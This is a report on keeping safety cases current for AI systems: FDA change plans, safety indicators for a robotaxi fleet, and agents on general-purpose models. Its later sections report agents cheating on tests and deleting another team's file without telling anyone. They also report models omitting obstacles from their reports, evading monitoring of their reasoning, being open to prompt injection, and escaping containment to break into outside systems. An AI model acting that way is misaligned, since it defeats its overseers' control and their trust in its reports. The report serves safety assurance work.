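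The same 300 patients had supplied the evidence for the first version. The developers trained the software on different patients, and using a test set twice does limited harm. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a new external validation, but they present repeated comparison on a fixed set of known cases as far more efficient than a new clinical study for each revision. It is certainly cheaper, but if IMVARIA tests a long series of updates on these patients, each result will be weaker evidence than the last, and none will show how the software performs on the patients hospitals are scanning now.

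### Use and criticism of the plans

Few makers have adopted the plans. Patryk Dabek and others at the Washington University School of Medicine found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had one (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. They worked from FDA databases, so some of the missing parts may be absent only from the public record, but users and outside experts still cannot check them.

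Dabek and colleagues call the low use of these plans a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. They found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that unidentified barriers remain. Timing may partly explain the low use, since the final guidance appeared only in December 2024. A maker also has to know in advance which changes it will want, and it may prefer a new submission to a plan that restricts it for years.

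A more serious criticism is that the maker judges its own updates. The FDA reviews the method beforehand, but when the maker next applies for authorisation, it does not intend to reconsider whether changes made under the plan were adequate. A weak pass mark could affect several versions before anyone outside the company questions it. Defenders can reply that the maker must keep records of each change and faces penalties for departing from the plan. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that benefit patients. This is a fair point, since delaying a correction can also cause harm, but it supports advance approval in general, not wide margins or repeated use of the same test patients.

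The law contains one protection against bio-creep between products. Under the 510(k) route, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. A competitor therefore cannot compare its device with a version whose performance has declined within the allowed margin, unless the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission. Within a single product, the protection depends on the protocol the FDA authorised, and the agency decides case by case which changes and evidence are acceptable.

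Plans work best for routine retraining and are least useful for hazards that nobody foresaw, such as the prostate cancer tool's incomplete marking of affected tissue. An existing plan is unlikely to cover a correction that requires a new type of input or changes the tool's purpose, so the maker will probably need a new submission. The correction that patients need most urgently may therefore have to wait for review.

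## How can a safety case be kept current, and what should trigger a review?

A predetermined change control plan covers only the updates that the maker foresaw. A safety case can also become wrong without any update, for example when night driving increases in winter. To keep the case current, someone has to compare its argument with what happens on the road and have the authority to act when they no longer match.

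For many AI components, a safety assessment can be sound at release and become invalid later, so an argument that needs revision was not necessarily wrong when it was approved. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) explains that, on the traditional view, engineers should rarely change an argument after approval, and an argument that needs changing was invalid from the start. This view discourages makers from looking for problems, because it makes every revision look like an admission of error.

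### The world as imagined and the world as observed

The 2019 framework of McDermid and colleagues distinguishes the real world, the world as imagined and the world as observed. The real world is the city with everything in it. The world as imagined is the engineers' picture of the city at design time, including the hazard list, the operational domain and figures such as 200 encounters per vehicle a year. The world as observed is what engineers can reconstruct from operating data.

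The imagined world differs from the real one when an assumption is wrong or missing, as when Waymo's software had no rule to stop for deep water on fast roads. The observed world differs from the real one because data are incomplete. If heavy rain hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the laser sensor, the log will not show that person unless the car hits them. Engineers can measure only the difference between the imagined and observed worlds. For example, if the log shows 260 encounters per vehicle a year instead of the assumed 200, expected collisions rise from 0.2 to 0.26 a year, just above the fleet's criterion of 0.25. If the imagined and observed worlds match, engineers can be reassured only as far as the data are good, because both worlds may leave out the same thing.

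McDermid and colleagues use machine learning to extract evidence from the operating data and feed it into the safety case. This evidence might show, for instance, that missed detections cluster at a few junctions. Approval has two phases. A regulator can initially judge only an argument about the world as imagined before deployment, then judge it again once there is evidence from operation. For the example vehicle, the first approval might cover 100 cars on a few routes, and the second the whole fleet.

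The framework's one trial concerned hospital care after oesophagectomy, surgery to remove all or part of the gullet. The setting suited a comparison of expectations with records, because hospitals record treatment in detail. But people deliver that care, so the trial is weak evidence about a vehicle whose software changes every few weeks. The trial also did not take a safety case through the second phase of approval, the phase that would keep the case current.

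### Dynamic safety cases and practical drift

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed a similar idea four years earlier in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), using an example from aviation. In their repeating cycle, engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor those points in operation, analyse the data to update their confidence in the affected claims, and respond by changing the system or the argument.

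The proposal left most of the practical work open. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, object that this early research did not explain how to define the monitors, link their results to the argument or respond to them. Later research addresses parts of the problem. Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, connect the safety case to the software operators use to supervise a remote system. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ENTRUST, a method that combines verification during design and in use, but finds that most runtime methods are only weakly connected to the results from design.

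In what Denney and Pai call practical drift, staff relax a safeguard slightly to improve service, nothing bad happens, and they relax it again. Because there are no incidents, the system appears as safe as before although the risk has grown. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) shows how to calculate the increase in risk before an accident happens.

Their example, with invented numbers, is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images of the runway's centre line, and a safeguard disengages the network if its estimate becomes unreliable. In 32 flight tests, the safeguard worked 24 times, or 75%. The safety case allows it to fail at most twice in ten taxi operations under the same conditions. After deployment, the operator lets the network stay in control for longer, so that aircraft clear the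 runway faster. In the next ten operations, the safeguard fails four times by the original definition. Adding these results to the tests gives a new estimate of its reliability:

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%

The estimated chance that the runway markings are hidden also rises, from 5% to 6.7%. The probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway therefore increases from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a factor of 1.49. Aviation authorities usually sort risks into broad categories, and this one remains "low", so a manager who watched only the category would see no change. When the operator then relaxes the emergency braking as well, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000. This is 15 times the original figure and above the permitted level, even if no aircraft has yet left a runway.

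The example may understate the first increase, because it counts six successful disengagements but only four occasions with hidden markings, and each successful disengagement also requires such an occasion. It still supports the rule that engineers should not redefine a measurement when operations change. If they had counted failures by the relaxed standard, some or all of the four would have disappeared from the record.

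### One claim about the pedestrian detector

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. UL 4600, last revised in March 2023 (UL, 2023), requires such indicators. Lagging indicators count past harm, such as collisions. Leading indicators are meant to give warning before harm occurs, and *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of pedestrians that a single sensor fails to detect. According to Ratiu and colleagues, lagging indicators alone do not satisfy the standard. The standard also highly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with the harm that followed, so that engineers can correct the indicators.

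Koopman (2021) divides the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians into three narrower claims: it detects them, steers around them, and stops if it cannot steer around them. The example vehicle only brakes, so its argument is simpler. The thresholds below follow from the fleet's criterion of 0.25 collisions a year.

| Claim | Indicator | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detections cause at most 0.25 collisions a year | Expected collisions, recalculated from the latest data | More than 0.25 |
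| The detector misses at most one encounter in 10,000 | Times the emergency brake fires for a pedestrian the camera did not report, per 50,000 encounters | 10 or more |
| The emergency brake catches 99 of every 100 misses | Share caught in staged tests | Less than 98.75% |
| Each vehicle has about 200 encounters a year | Encounters in the log | More than 250 |

The fleet has 50,000 encounters a quarter, in which a detector exactly at its limit would cause about five such brake activations. If there are 11 in one quarter, the estimated miss rate is 2.2 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 4.0, so the claim about the detector is probably false.

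The next claim up is the limit on collisions. At the new miss rate, the fleet would miss about 44 pedestrians a year and hit 0.44 of them on average, which is above the limit of 0.25. A smaller breach might not have affected this claim, which holds as long as the detector misses no more than 1.25 encounters in 10,000. At 2.2 in 10,000, it would hold only if the brake caught more than 99.4% of misses, and the team has evidence for only 99%. The top claim, that the vehicle is sufficiently safe on the city's streets, depends on the claim about collisions. The operator therefore no longer has a valid argument for running the service as it is, even though there was a 90% chance that the fleet would get through the quarter without hitting anyone the detector had missed.

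*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) states that no invalid safety argument should remain in force after deployment. Narrowing the claim is usually the quickest way to restore a valid argument. If eight of the 11 events happened at night, the operator can suspend night service while engineers look for the cause. The remaining three events a quarter imply about 0.12 collisions a year, which meets the criterion. With so few events, the true figure could be as high as 0.35, so the operator needs to monitor the narrower claim closely. Ratiu and colleagues list other responses, such as lower speeds, more frequent maintenance, new training data and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. They also require the operator to find the root cause of each breach and to revise the indicators if they gave too little warning.

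Under UL 4600, a breach means that the claim is false, which is too strong for an indicator based on chance events. A detector exactly at its limit would breach this indicator in about 3% of quarters, or once every eight years. Missed problems are more worrying, because even if the detector's miss rate doubled, it would breach the indicator in only about half of all quarters. A quarter without a breach is therefore weak evidence that the detector still meets its limit. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can fail without any breach of its indicator.

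Ratiu and colleagues propose eight "meta-SPIs", which check whether the safety performance indicators (SPIs) themselves work. One detects collisions that happen without an earlier breach of a lower-level indicator. Another detects repeated breaches of the same indicator before the team has finished analysing the first, which shows that the team has fallen behind and should restrict the service at once. A third detects breaches that continue after a supposed fix. Waymo's school-bus incidents would have met this condition because they continued after the recall software was in place. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet validated the scheme on a real fleet.

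### A rule that lowers confidence quickly

Confidence in a claim can rise or fall by degrees, even though an indicator either breaches its threshold or does not. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a rule that raises confidence slowly while an indicator stays within its threshold and lowers it at once after a breach. They reason that a period without violations is weak evidence of safety, while a violation may require prompt action.

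The rule extends the notation of CUBICS, the method that counts a detector's failures by situation. It adds a disbelief d = s / (r + s + W) to the belief b and the uncertainty u, where r and s count the observations for and against a claim, and W is again 2. The three values add up to 1 and together form an opinion ω about the claim.

There is one opinion about the claim, ω_c, and another about the indicator over a short window, ω_SPI. The updated opinion is

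ω_c′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω_c ⊕ ω_SPI)

The ⊕ operator adds the new evidence to the old. The ¬ operator swaps belief and disbelief, so evidence of a violation becomes an attack on the claim. The ⊠ operator then moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the strength of that attack, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

Suppose a claim starts with 94 observations in favour and 4 against, giving a belief of 0.94. In the next window of ten camera frames, two violate the threshold. Adding this evidence lowers belief only to 102/110, or 0.93. The indicator's disbelief is 2/12, and if the rule moves that share of the updated belief to disbelief, belief falls to 0.77. Returning to 0.94 would then take 31 windows without a violation.

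Herd and Heinemann tested the rule on software that detects traffic cones around roadworks in a driving simulator. In earlier tests, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. In the simulation, a frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half the cones within a set distance. Each window contained ten frames. When some cones blocked the view of others, belief in the claim fell at once and recovered slowly. Belief rose during a drive without violations. After a short night drive, much of the uncertainty remained because there was little evidence.

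The simulation shows that the formula behaves as intended, but not that the resulting number is a good guide to safety, and a simple calculation gives reason for doubt. As evidence accumulates, each good window adds less to belief, but each violation still removes the same share of it. Suppose one frame in 1,000 violates the threshold, and this rate is acceptable and never changes. Starting from the example above, belief would fall to about 22% after 50,000 frames, which is less than an hour and a half of driving at ten frames a second, and would approach zero with more driving. The rule therefore suits violations that should never happen, or needs some way to discount old evidence. Herd and Heinemann suggest discounting stale evidence but leave the details to future work.

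Using the rule on a road raises two further problems. The exact position of every cone is available in the simulator but not in a real car. The rule also assumes that successive windows are independent, but a car that misses a cone in one second will often miss it in the next. Herd and Heinemann recommend acting only when a drop in confidence has lasted for a minimum period. This would prevent erratic reactions but lose some of the speed they designed the rule for.

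### Machine-readable cases and reusable templates

A safety case will soon go out of date if people have to edit a document every time the evidence changes. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes storing each piece of evidence as a record that software can check. The record names the property, the metric, the measured value and the conditions under which the result applies. It also contains a cryptographic hash, a code calculated from the model or data file, so that anyone can verify which version the result describes. Rules combine the records into a safety case. When a component changes, the software rechecks only the claims that depend on it, which automates part of change impact analysis.

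Zhao's framework has one worked example, a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The developers merge 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 that are 80% accurate, and the software calculates an accuracy of 92% without testing the merged collection. After release, the share of answers with factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. The system alerts an engineer when the rate passes 3% and restores the previous version when it passes 4%.

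The example also shows the danger of automatic responses. The errors probably arose because users had begun asking about topics that the documents covered poorly. An older version would probably cover those topics no better, so restoring it would not solve the problem. Sampling error could also make the system restore the old version by mistake. If the true error rate were 3.5%, the rate in a sample of 1,000 answers would exceed 4% about one time in six. Zhao accepts that some judgements need people and proposes a signed expert review, which the software can require.

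*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, derived from a review of 112 studies. The templates include a pattern for models that change after release. Teams can use a template as a reminder to state the conditions under which each claim holds and what would require a review. The paper also describes three supporting tools: one that helps developers build a case, one that lets a regulator or accredited body check it, and a registry that preserves each approved version.

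Lee, Zhu and colleagues illustrate the templates with an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. This example can show whether a template fits a real system, but only a record of several updates could show whether it keeps a case valid, and such records are rare. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing tools seldom connect live measurements, the history of a model, the people accountable for it and evidence of compliance. The technical parts of a live safety case exist, but people have little experience of running them together for years.

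### Calendar, event or threshold

Reviews can start on a fixed date, after a particular event, or when a measurement crosses a threshold.

| Trigger | Example | Works well for | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Annual review | New knowledge, changed public expectations, indicators that have stopped recording | Anything that happens between reviews |
| Event | Software update, injury, new streets | Changes with a known date, which the team can assess in advance | Gradual change |
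| Measured threshold | Ten brake activations per 50,000 encounters | Gradual change in something the team measures | Anything the team does not measure |

A planned event is the best trigger when there is one, because the review can happen before anyone is at risk. For example, an operator that intends to serve streets around schools can count the encounters there before service begins. A threshold would reveal a problem only after the cars had been driving there for some time. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* adds new laws, standards and best practices to the list of events, but treats field evidence as the main reason to revise an argument.

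Calendar reviews are slow to catch changes. If a change can happen at any time, an annual review will find it six months later on average. But calendar reviews are the only trigger that works when nothing appears to be wrong. For example, if a software fault stopped the cars from recording brake activations, the indicator would fall to zero, and this would look like an excellent result until someone investigated.

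The interval between assessments should depend on the system. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023; first published in German in 2021), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, ties the interval to the expected speed of change. It also lists "control of dynamics", meaning control of changes during operation, as a separate risk area under fairness, transparency and reliability, so a team has to address change separately for each.

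A team that knows its margin can use this principle to calculate how often to check an assumption. In the earlier example, the share of night driving could rise from 10% to 21% before the detector exceeded its limit. If the share rises by 5 percentage points a month, that margin lasts about two months. A monthly check would leave time to act, but a quarterly check could come too late. The same team might check the braking distance only once a year, because brakes wear slowly and mechanics inspect them anyway.

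### A schedule for the example fleet

The schedule below combines these ideas for the fleet of 1,000 vehicles. Its periods are a proposal based on the example's numbers, and no standard requires them. The schedule needs an operations manager, a monitoring engineer, an owner of the safety case, and an assessor who does not report to the development team. A director is accountable for the whole service.

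| When | Work | Responsible | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Check that every car is reporting, and count encounters and brake activations | Monitoring engineer | Log with the software version for each entry |
| Monthly | Compare night driving, weather and routes with the assumptions | Owner of the safety case | Signed comparison, with any assumption that no longer holds |
| Quarterly | Recalculate the miss rate and expected collisions, and review labelled images by situation | Owner of the safety case | New estimates and the claims they affect |
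| Before an update or new route | Renew the affected evidence and reconsider the thresholds | Independent assessor | Approval that names the version and streets |
| Within 24 hours of a breach or an injury | Restrict the service | Operations manager | Restriction and the reason for it |
| Within 7 days of a breach or an injury | Find the root cause, or report that there is none yet | Owner of the safety case | Cause report |
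| Before lifting a restriction | Check the correction and the revised argument | Independent assessor | New numbered version of the safety case |
| Yearly | Search for missing hazards and for indicators that failed to give warning | Independent assessor and director | Decision to continue, restrict or retire the service |

According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires every entry to include the software version. Without it, an average could hide a bad release, as Waymo's pooled crash figures can. The standard also requires engineers to consider new thresholds with every update. For example, if a new emergency brake catches only 98 of every 100 misses, the detector's limit has to fall from 1.25 to about 0.6 misses in 10,000 to keep expected collisions at 0.25 a year.

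The counts can update every day, but the team should compare them with the threshold only once a quarter, or use a sequential test, because repeating an ordinary test every day would produce many more false alarms.

Herd and Heinemann expect operators to watch live trends, while regulators and auditors may prefer periodic summaries that show how each violation affected a claim and who decided what to do. The operator should also keep superseded versions of the safety case, because an investigator will want to know what the operator believed on the day of an accident.

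### Objections to a live safety case

Automated updating can make people more confident in an argument that is wrong. If the engineers have left out a hazard, no indicator tracks it, and each uneventful month seems to confirm that the system is safe. Waymo's cars apparently operated for about four years without the rule for flooded fast roads, and an indicator for pedestrian detection could have stayed within its threshold the whole time. The same problem affects the links between claims. Multiplying the detector's miss rate by the brake's failure rate is valid only if the two fail independently, and repeating the calculation every day with new numbers does not test whether they do.

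A version of this criticism applied to safety cases before anyone automated them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) note in *Safety Cases* that proponents have justified the method with theories of argument and plausible appeals to common sense. Better data cannot repair a badly constructed argument. A partial remedy is to let good results raise confidence only in the claim they measure, and to leave the list of hazards to people assigned to look for missing ones. The annual review in the schedule is meant to find them. Ratiu and colleagues' check for collisions that had no earlier warning also helps, but only after a collision.

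Indicators can also improve while safety gets worse. Suppose engineers set the emergency brake to fire later to give passengers a smoother ride. Some pedestrians will then step out of the way before it fires, so the number of activations falls and the detector appears to have improved, although the cars now come closer to people. This can happen unintentionally, but a team with a bonus for low numbers would have a motive to do it deliberately. Ratiu and colleagues list 11 challenges to indicators, but don't include deliberate manipulation. Denney and Pai's rule against redefining a measurement is the best available protection, and it works better if the independent assessor controls the definitions. It also helps to have a second measurement that the same change would not improve, such as the shortest distance between car and pedestrian in each encounter.

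The last objection is that people approve changes too slowly, since data arrive every second but the schedule allows a week to find a cause. The harm from that delay depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles expected to cause 0.44 collisions a year would cause 0.008 in a week, even without any restriction. A fleet of 100,000 with the same fault would cause 0.8, so a week would be far too long. Ratiu and colleagues likewise make the time allowed depend on fleet size and on how much the risk has grown.

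Larger fleets therefore need automatic responses, but these should only tighten restrictions. Software can safely be allowed to reduce speed or suspend night service when an indicator crosses its threshold, as long as the cars stop in suitable places and do not leave passengers stranded. A person should have to sign off on removing a restriction, raising a threshold or adding new streets. Delay then costs the operator revenue instead of putting pedestrians at risk. This gives the operator a reason to finish the analysis quickly, but also to press the assessor for early approval, so the assessor's pay and position should not depend on the decision.

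## What changes when the application runs on a general-purpose model or an agent?

The example fleet's schedule requires a review before every update, so the operator must control updates or at least be told about them. Often neither is true for software built on a general-purpose model, a large model that a supplier trains for many tasks and usually runs on its own computers. The application sends text to the model and gets text back. The application's owner cannot inspect the model's internal numbers, and the supplier can change them. Developers call the application an agent if it also lets the model take actions over many steps, such as searching files or editing a database.

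Suppose the fleet's operator adds an agent that reads the city's notices about roadworks, floods and street events every night and closes the affected streets to the cars. The hazard is that an unsafe street stays open, so that a car might drive into deep water. The operator's safety case allows the agent to miss at most one necessary closure in 1,000. (All the figures for this agent are invented.)

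### What the approval has to cover

Besides the notice x, the agent's response y at time t depends on five things:

yₜ = f(xₜ; θ, p, d, k, mₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers and p for the prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every notice. The documents the agent can look up are d, its tools and filters are k, and mₜ is its memory, the notes it has kept from earlier work. Each notice can then change the memory:

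mₜ₊₁ = g(mₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

An assessment provides evidence about one combination of the five. The supplier controls θ. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, point out that suppliers may update a model without notice, so the owner, unlike an aircraft maker, cannot freeze the configuration it assessed. A supplier can also retire the model, and the owner must then move to a replacement by a date it did not choose.

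The operator controls p and k and can change them in minutes without retraining the model. If passengers complain about detours, an employee might add an instruction to close a street only when the notice is definite. The agent would then leave a street open when the notice says flooding is "possible". A new tool can add a hazard as well as change the error rate. For example, an agent that can now reopen streets can cancel a closure that an employee made by hand.

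The city writes the documents, so they can change without any action by the operator. An outsider could also hide an instruction in one, an attack known as prompt injection.

Memory is the hardest of the five to control. After three false flood warnings from the drainage department, the agent might record that the department is usually wrong and stop closing streets when it issues a warning. The model, prompt and tools would still be the approved versions, so checking version numbers would not reveal the change. This resembles the practical drift that Denney and Pai described, except that nobody decides to relax the safeguard.

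Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory have shown that an agent's memory of particular incidents can make it behave less safely. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines a similar problem, which it calls "mis-evolution", in agents that extend their own memory and tools. An operator cannot assume that its own agent will drift at the rate seen in such tests, because the rate depends on what the agent encounters.

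### How much a different model can matter

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, shows how far models differ on identical tasks. One of its benchmarks covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

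The table combines figures from the tracker with others that Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* took from it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
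| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The three Google models differ by a factor of almost eight, so an operator should not assume that another model from the same company will behave like the one it assessed. The table does not measure the effect of a routine update, because these are separate models, not successive versions of one product.

Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Suppose the street-closing agent has ten chances a night to take a shortcut, such as marking a long notice as processed without reading all of it. If it took them independently at the rates in the table, it would cheat at least once on 8% of nights with GPT-6.2 Astra, 57% with Gemini 4 Neon and 87% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

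Those figures are only a rough guide, because an average over 25 scenarios doesn't show which ones went wrong. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. That model might be excellent or useless for closing streets, depending on which scenario it cheated in.

The result also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate on CheatBench, at 11%, but this is almost three times its rate in Gray Swan's test. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating. If so, deleting that instruction from a prompt could bring the cheating back.

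Resistance to prompt injection is a separate property. Fakti.bg reports that attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The street-closing agent reads documents from outside the company, so its operator needs evidence about prompt injection as well as cheating.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. However, the new models more often left known obstacles out of their reports. They were also less resistant to attempts to bypass their safety rules, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. For the street-closing agent, the omissions could matter more than the similar overall results. If the agent cannot open one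 of the night's notices and reports only that it has finished, nobody will know to check that street by hand. This would be a negative flip if the old version had reported the problem.

The measured rate of cheating can change between versions even if the true rate stays the same. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to read the full record of each test run and label any cheating. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. Suppose two versions both cheat in 10% of runs, but the monitor catches 80% of the old version's cheating and only 60% of the new one's. The measured rate would fall from 8% to 6%, so the update would look like an improvement.

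That example is invented, but the concern is real. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and that it showed more signs of telling tests from real use.

An operator can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the operator's own examples. Lee, Zhu and colleagues include fine-tuning among the changes that invalidate existing evidence. The supplier has never tested the fine-tuned model, so the operator should treat it like a retrained pedestrian detector.

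### What the usual remedies leave uncovered

Some suppliers let customers request a fixed version of a model, so that a new release does not replace it automatically. θ then stays the same until the supplier retires that version, but the supplier can still change the filters it runs around the model. A stricter filter against chemical weapons might block a notice about a chemical spill, for example, and the agent would leave the street open. An old version also keeps its known weaknesses, as the first Epic Sepsis Model did in the hospitals that kept using it.

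An operator can avoid forced replacement by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. The operator then has to provide the filters, security and corrections that a supplier would otherwise handle.

A regression suite is a fixed set of test cases that the team reruns after every change. It suits the street-closing agent better than the pedestrian detector because the team can replay old notices exactly. As with the Sizewell B software, a limit of one failure in 1,000 cases requires about 3,000 cases without a failure. At 20 closures a night, that would take 150 nights of live operation, but perhaps a few hours with archived notices.

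Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single run of the test suite can miss intermittent failures. A notice that the agent mishandles one time in five will pass a single test 80% of the time. Running the test five times would expose the failure 67% of the time, but a failure that occurs one time in 20 would still go undetected 77% of the time.

The operator may not know that anything has changed, so it also needs a way to decide when to run the full suite. The operator could run 100 randomly chosen cases every day and investigate when at least five fail. If these cases normally fail 1% of the time and a silent change raises that to 10%, the check has a 98% chance of raising an alarm on the first day. False alarms would occur about once every ten months. A rise from 1% to 2% would usually go unnoticed for weeks, so the daily check cannot replace the full suite.

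Many test suites start each case with an empty memory, so they cannot detect drift. The team should run the same cases with a copy of the agent's current memory and with the approved memory. If the agent misses flood closures only with the current memory, the change in memory is the cause.

A contract can require the supplier to warn the operator before a change. This helps only if the operator has time to finish its reassessment before the change takes effect. If the operator needs six weeks to renew its evidence and gets four, it must either use an unassessed model for two weeks or have staff read the notices by hand, so it needs enough trained staff to take over. The contract should cover changes to filters as well as to the model. Even with early warning, the operator will not know from the supplier how the change will affect its application, because the supplier has not tested that application.

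Memory checkpoints are saved copies of the agent's notes that the operator can restore if the agent starts to behave badly. Restoring a copy from before the drift began removes the bad notes along with any useful ones made since, such as the new name of a street. The team may not know when the drift began, and so which copy is safe to restore. If it saves a copy every Sunday and needs ten days to notice a problem, the latest copy may already contain the fault. Rollback does not undo actions, so staff must check every street the agent left open after the drift began. If the drainage department keeps issuing false alarms, the agent may write the same note again.

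### The principle of runtime assurance

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing agents. One of its ten principles, runtime assurance, requires that an agent's accumulated state and actions keep satisfying the properties that its developers and deployers validated, even as its inputs and surroundings change. The table below shows how the companion report divides the work, and the last column applies this to the fleet.

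| Party | Duties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Protect skills and retrieved documents from tampering, check new information before it enters long-term memory, build checkpoints for rollback | Reject a note that would make the agent ignore a whole department |
| Deployer | Keep sessions separate, set thresholds for intervention, maintain rules for keeping, accessing and restoring memory | Suspend the agent if it misses two closures in a month |
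| Cloud platform | Isolate each session's state and resources, and clear them when the session ends | Keep another customer's data out of the agent's working files |
| Shared | Monitor for drift independently of the agent | Compare the agent's closures with a sample that staff decide by hand |

Independent monitoring is the most valuable requirement, because an agent that omits obstacles from its reports is a poor source of evidence about itself. It is also the least clearly assigned, because the companion report allows the developer, the platform or a separate organisation to provide it, and each could assume that another was doing so. The operator should name the provider in its safety case.

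The list for this principle includes no duties for the company that trained the underlying model, unless that company also builds the agent or runs the platform. A supplier could therefore replace the model without breaching any listed duty, and the deployer would have to discover the effect through monitoring.

The principle also aims to distinguish an agent that still performs as validated from one that has drifted. A difference in memory is weak evidence of danger, since an agent that has learned a new street name has improved, so the operator has to test whether the agent still closes the right streets. According to the companion report, the evidence for its principles varies in maturity. The report leaves the safe retirement of agents to later work.

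### When frontier developers test their own models again

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, mostly reassess them at particular events. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires tests of dangerous capabilities during development and before deployment. Because releases have become frequent, the framework relies on quick tests, with periodic deeper studies to check that they are still valid. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in an area such as cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

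An incident in July 2026 showed that release is too late for some checks. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused some work and set out to revise the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as a goal the company was still working towards.

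OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in a closed environment, use by employees, and release to customers. A model can advance only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The safeguards need their own review because containment that holds one model may not hold a more capable one. OpenAI therefore continually tests the research environment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of it.

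According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI replays records of real tasks from its internal coding assistant to see how a model tends to behave before employees use it for practical work. For its most capable models, OpenAI also uses outside testers before public release and reviews alerts from employees' use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed. An application's owner could replay its own records in the same way, as the street-closing team does with old notices.

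Alarms can also trigger a reassessment. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this does not shorten the time people take to decide, and most of the September delay came after a person had started to investigate.

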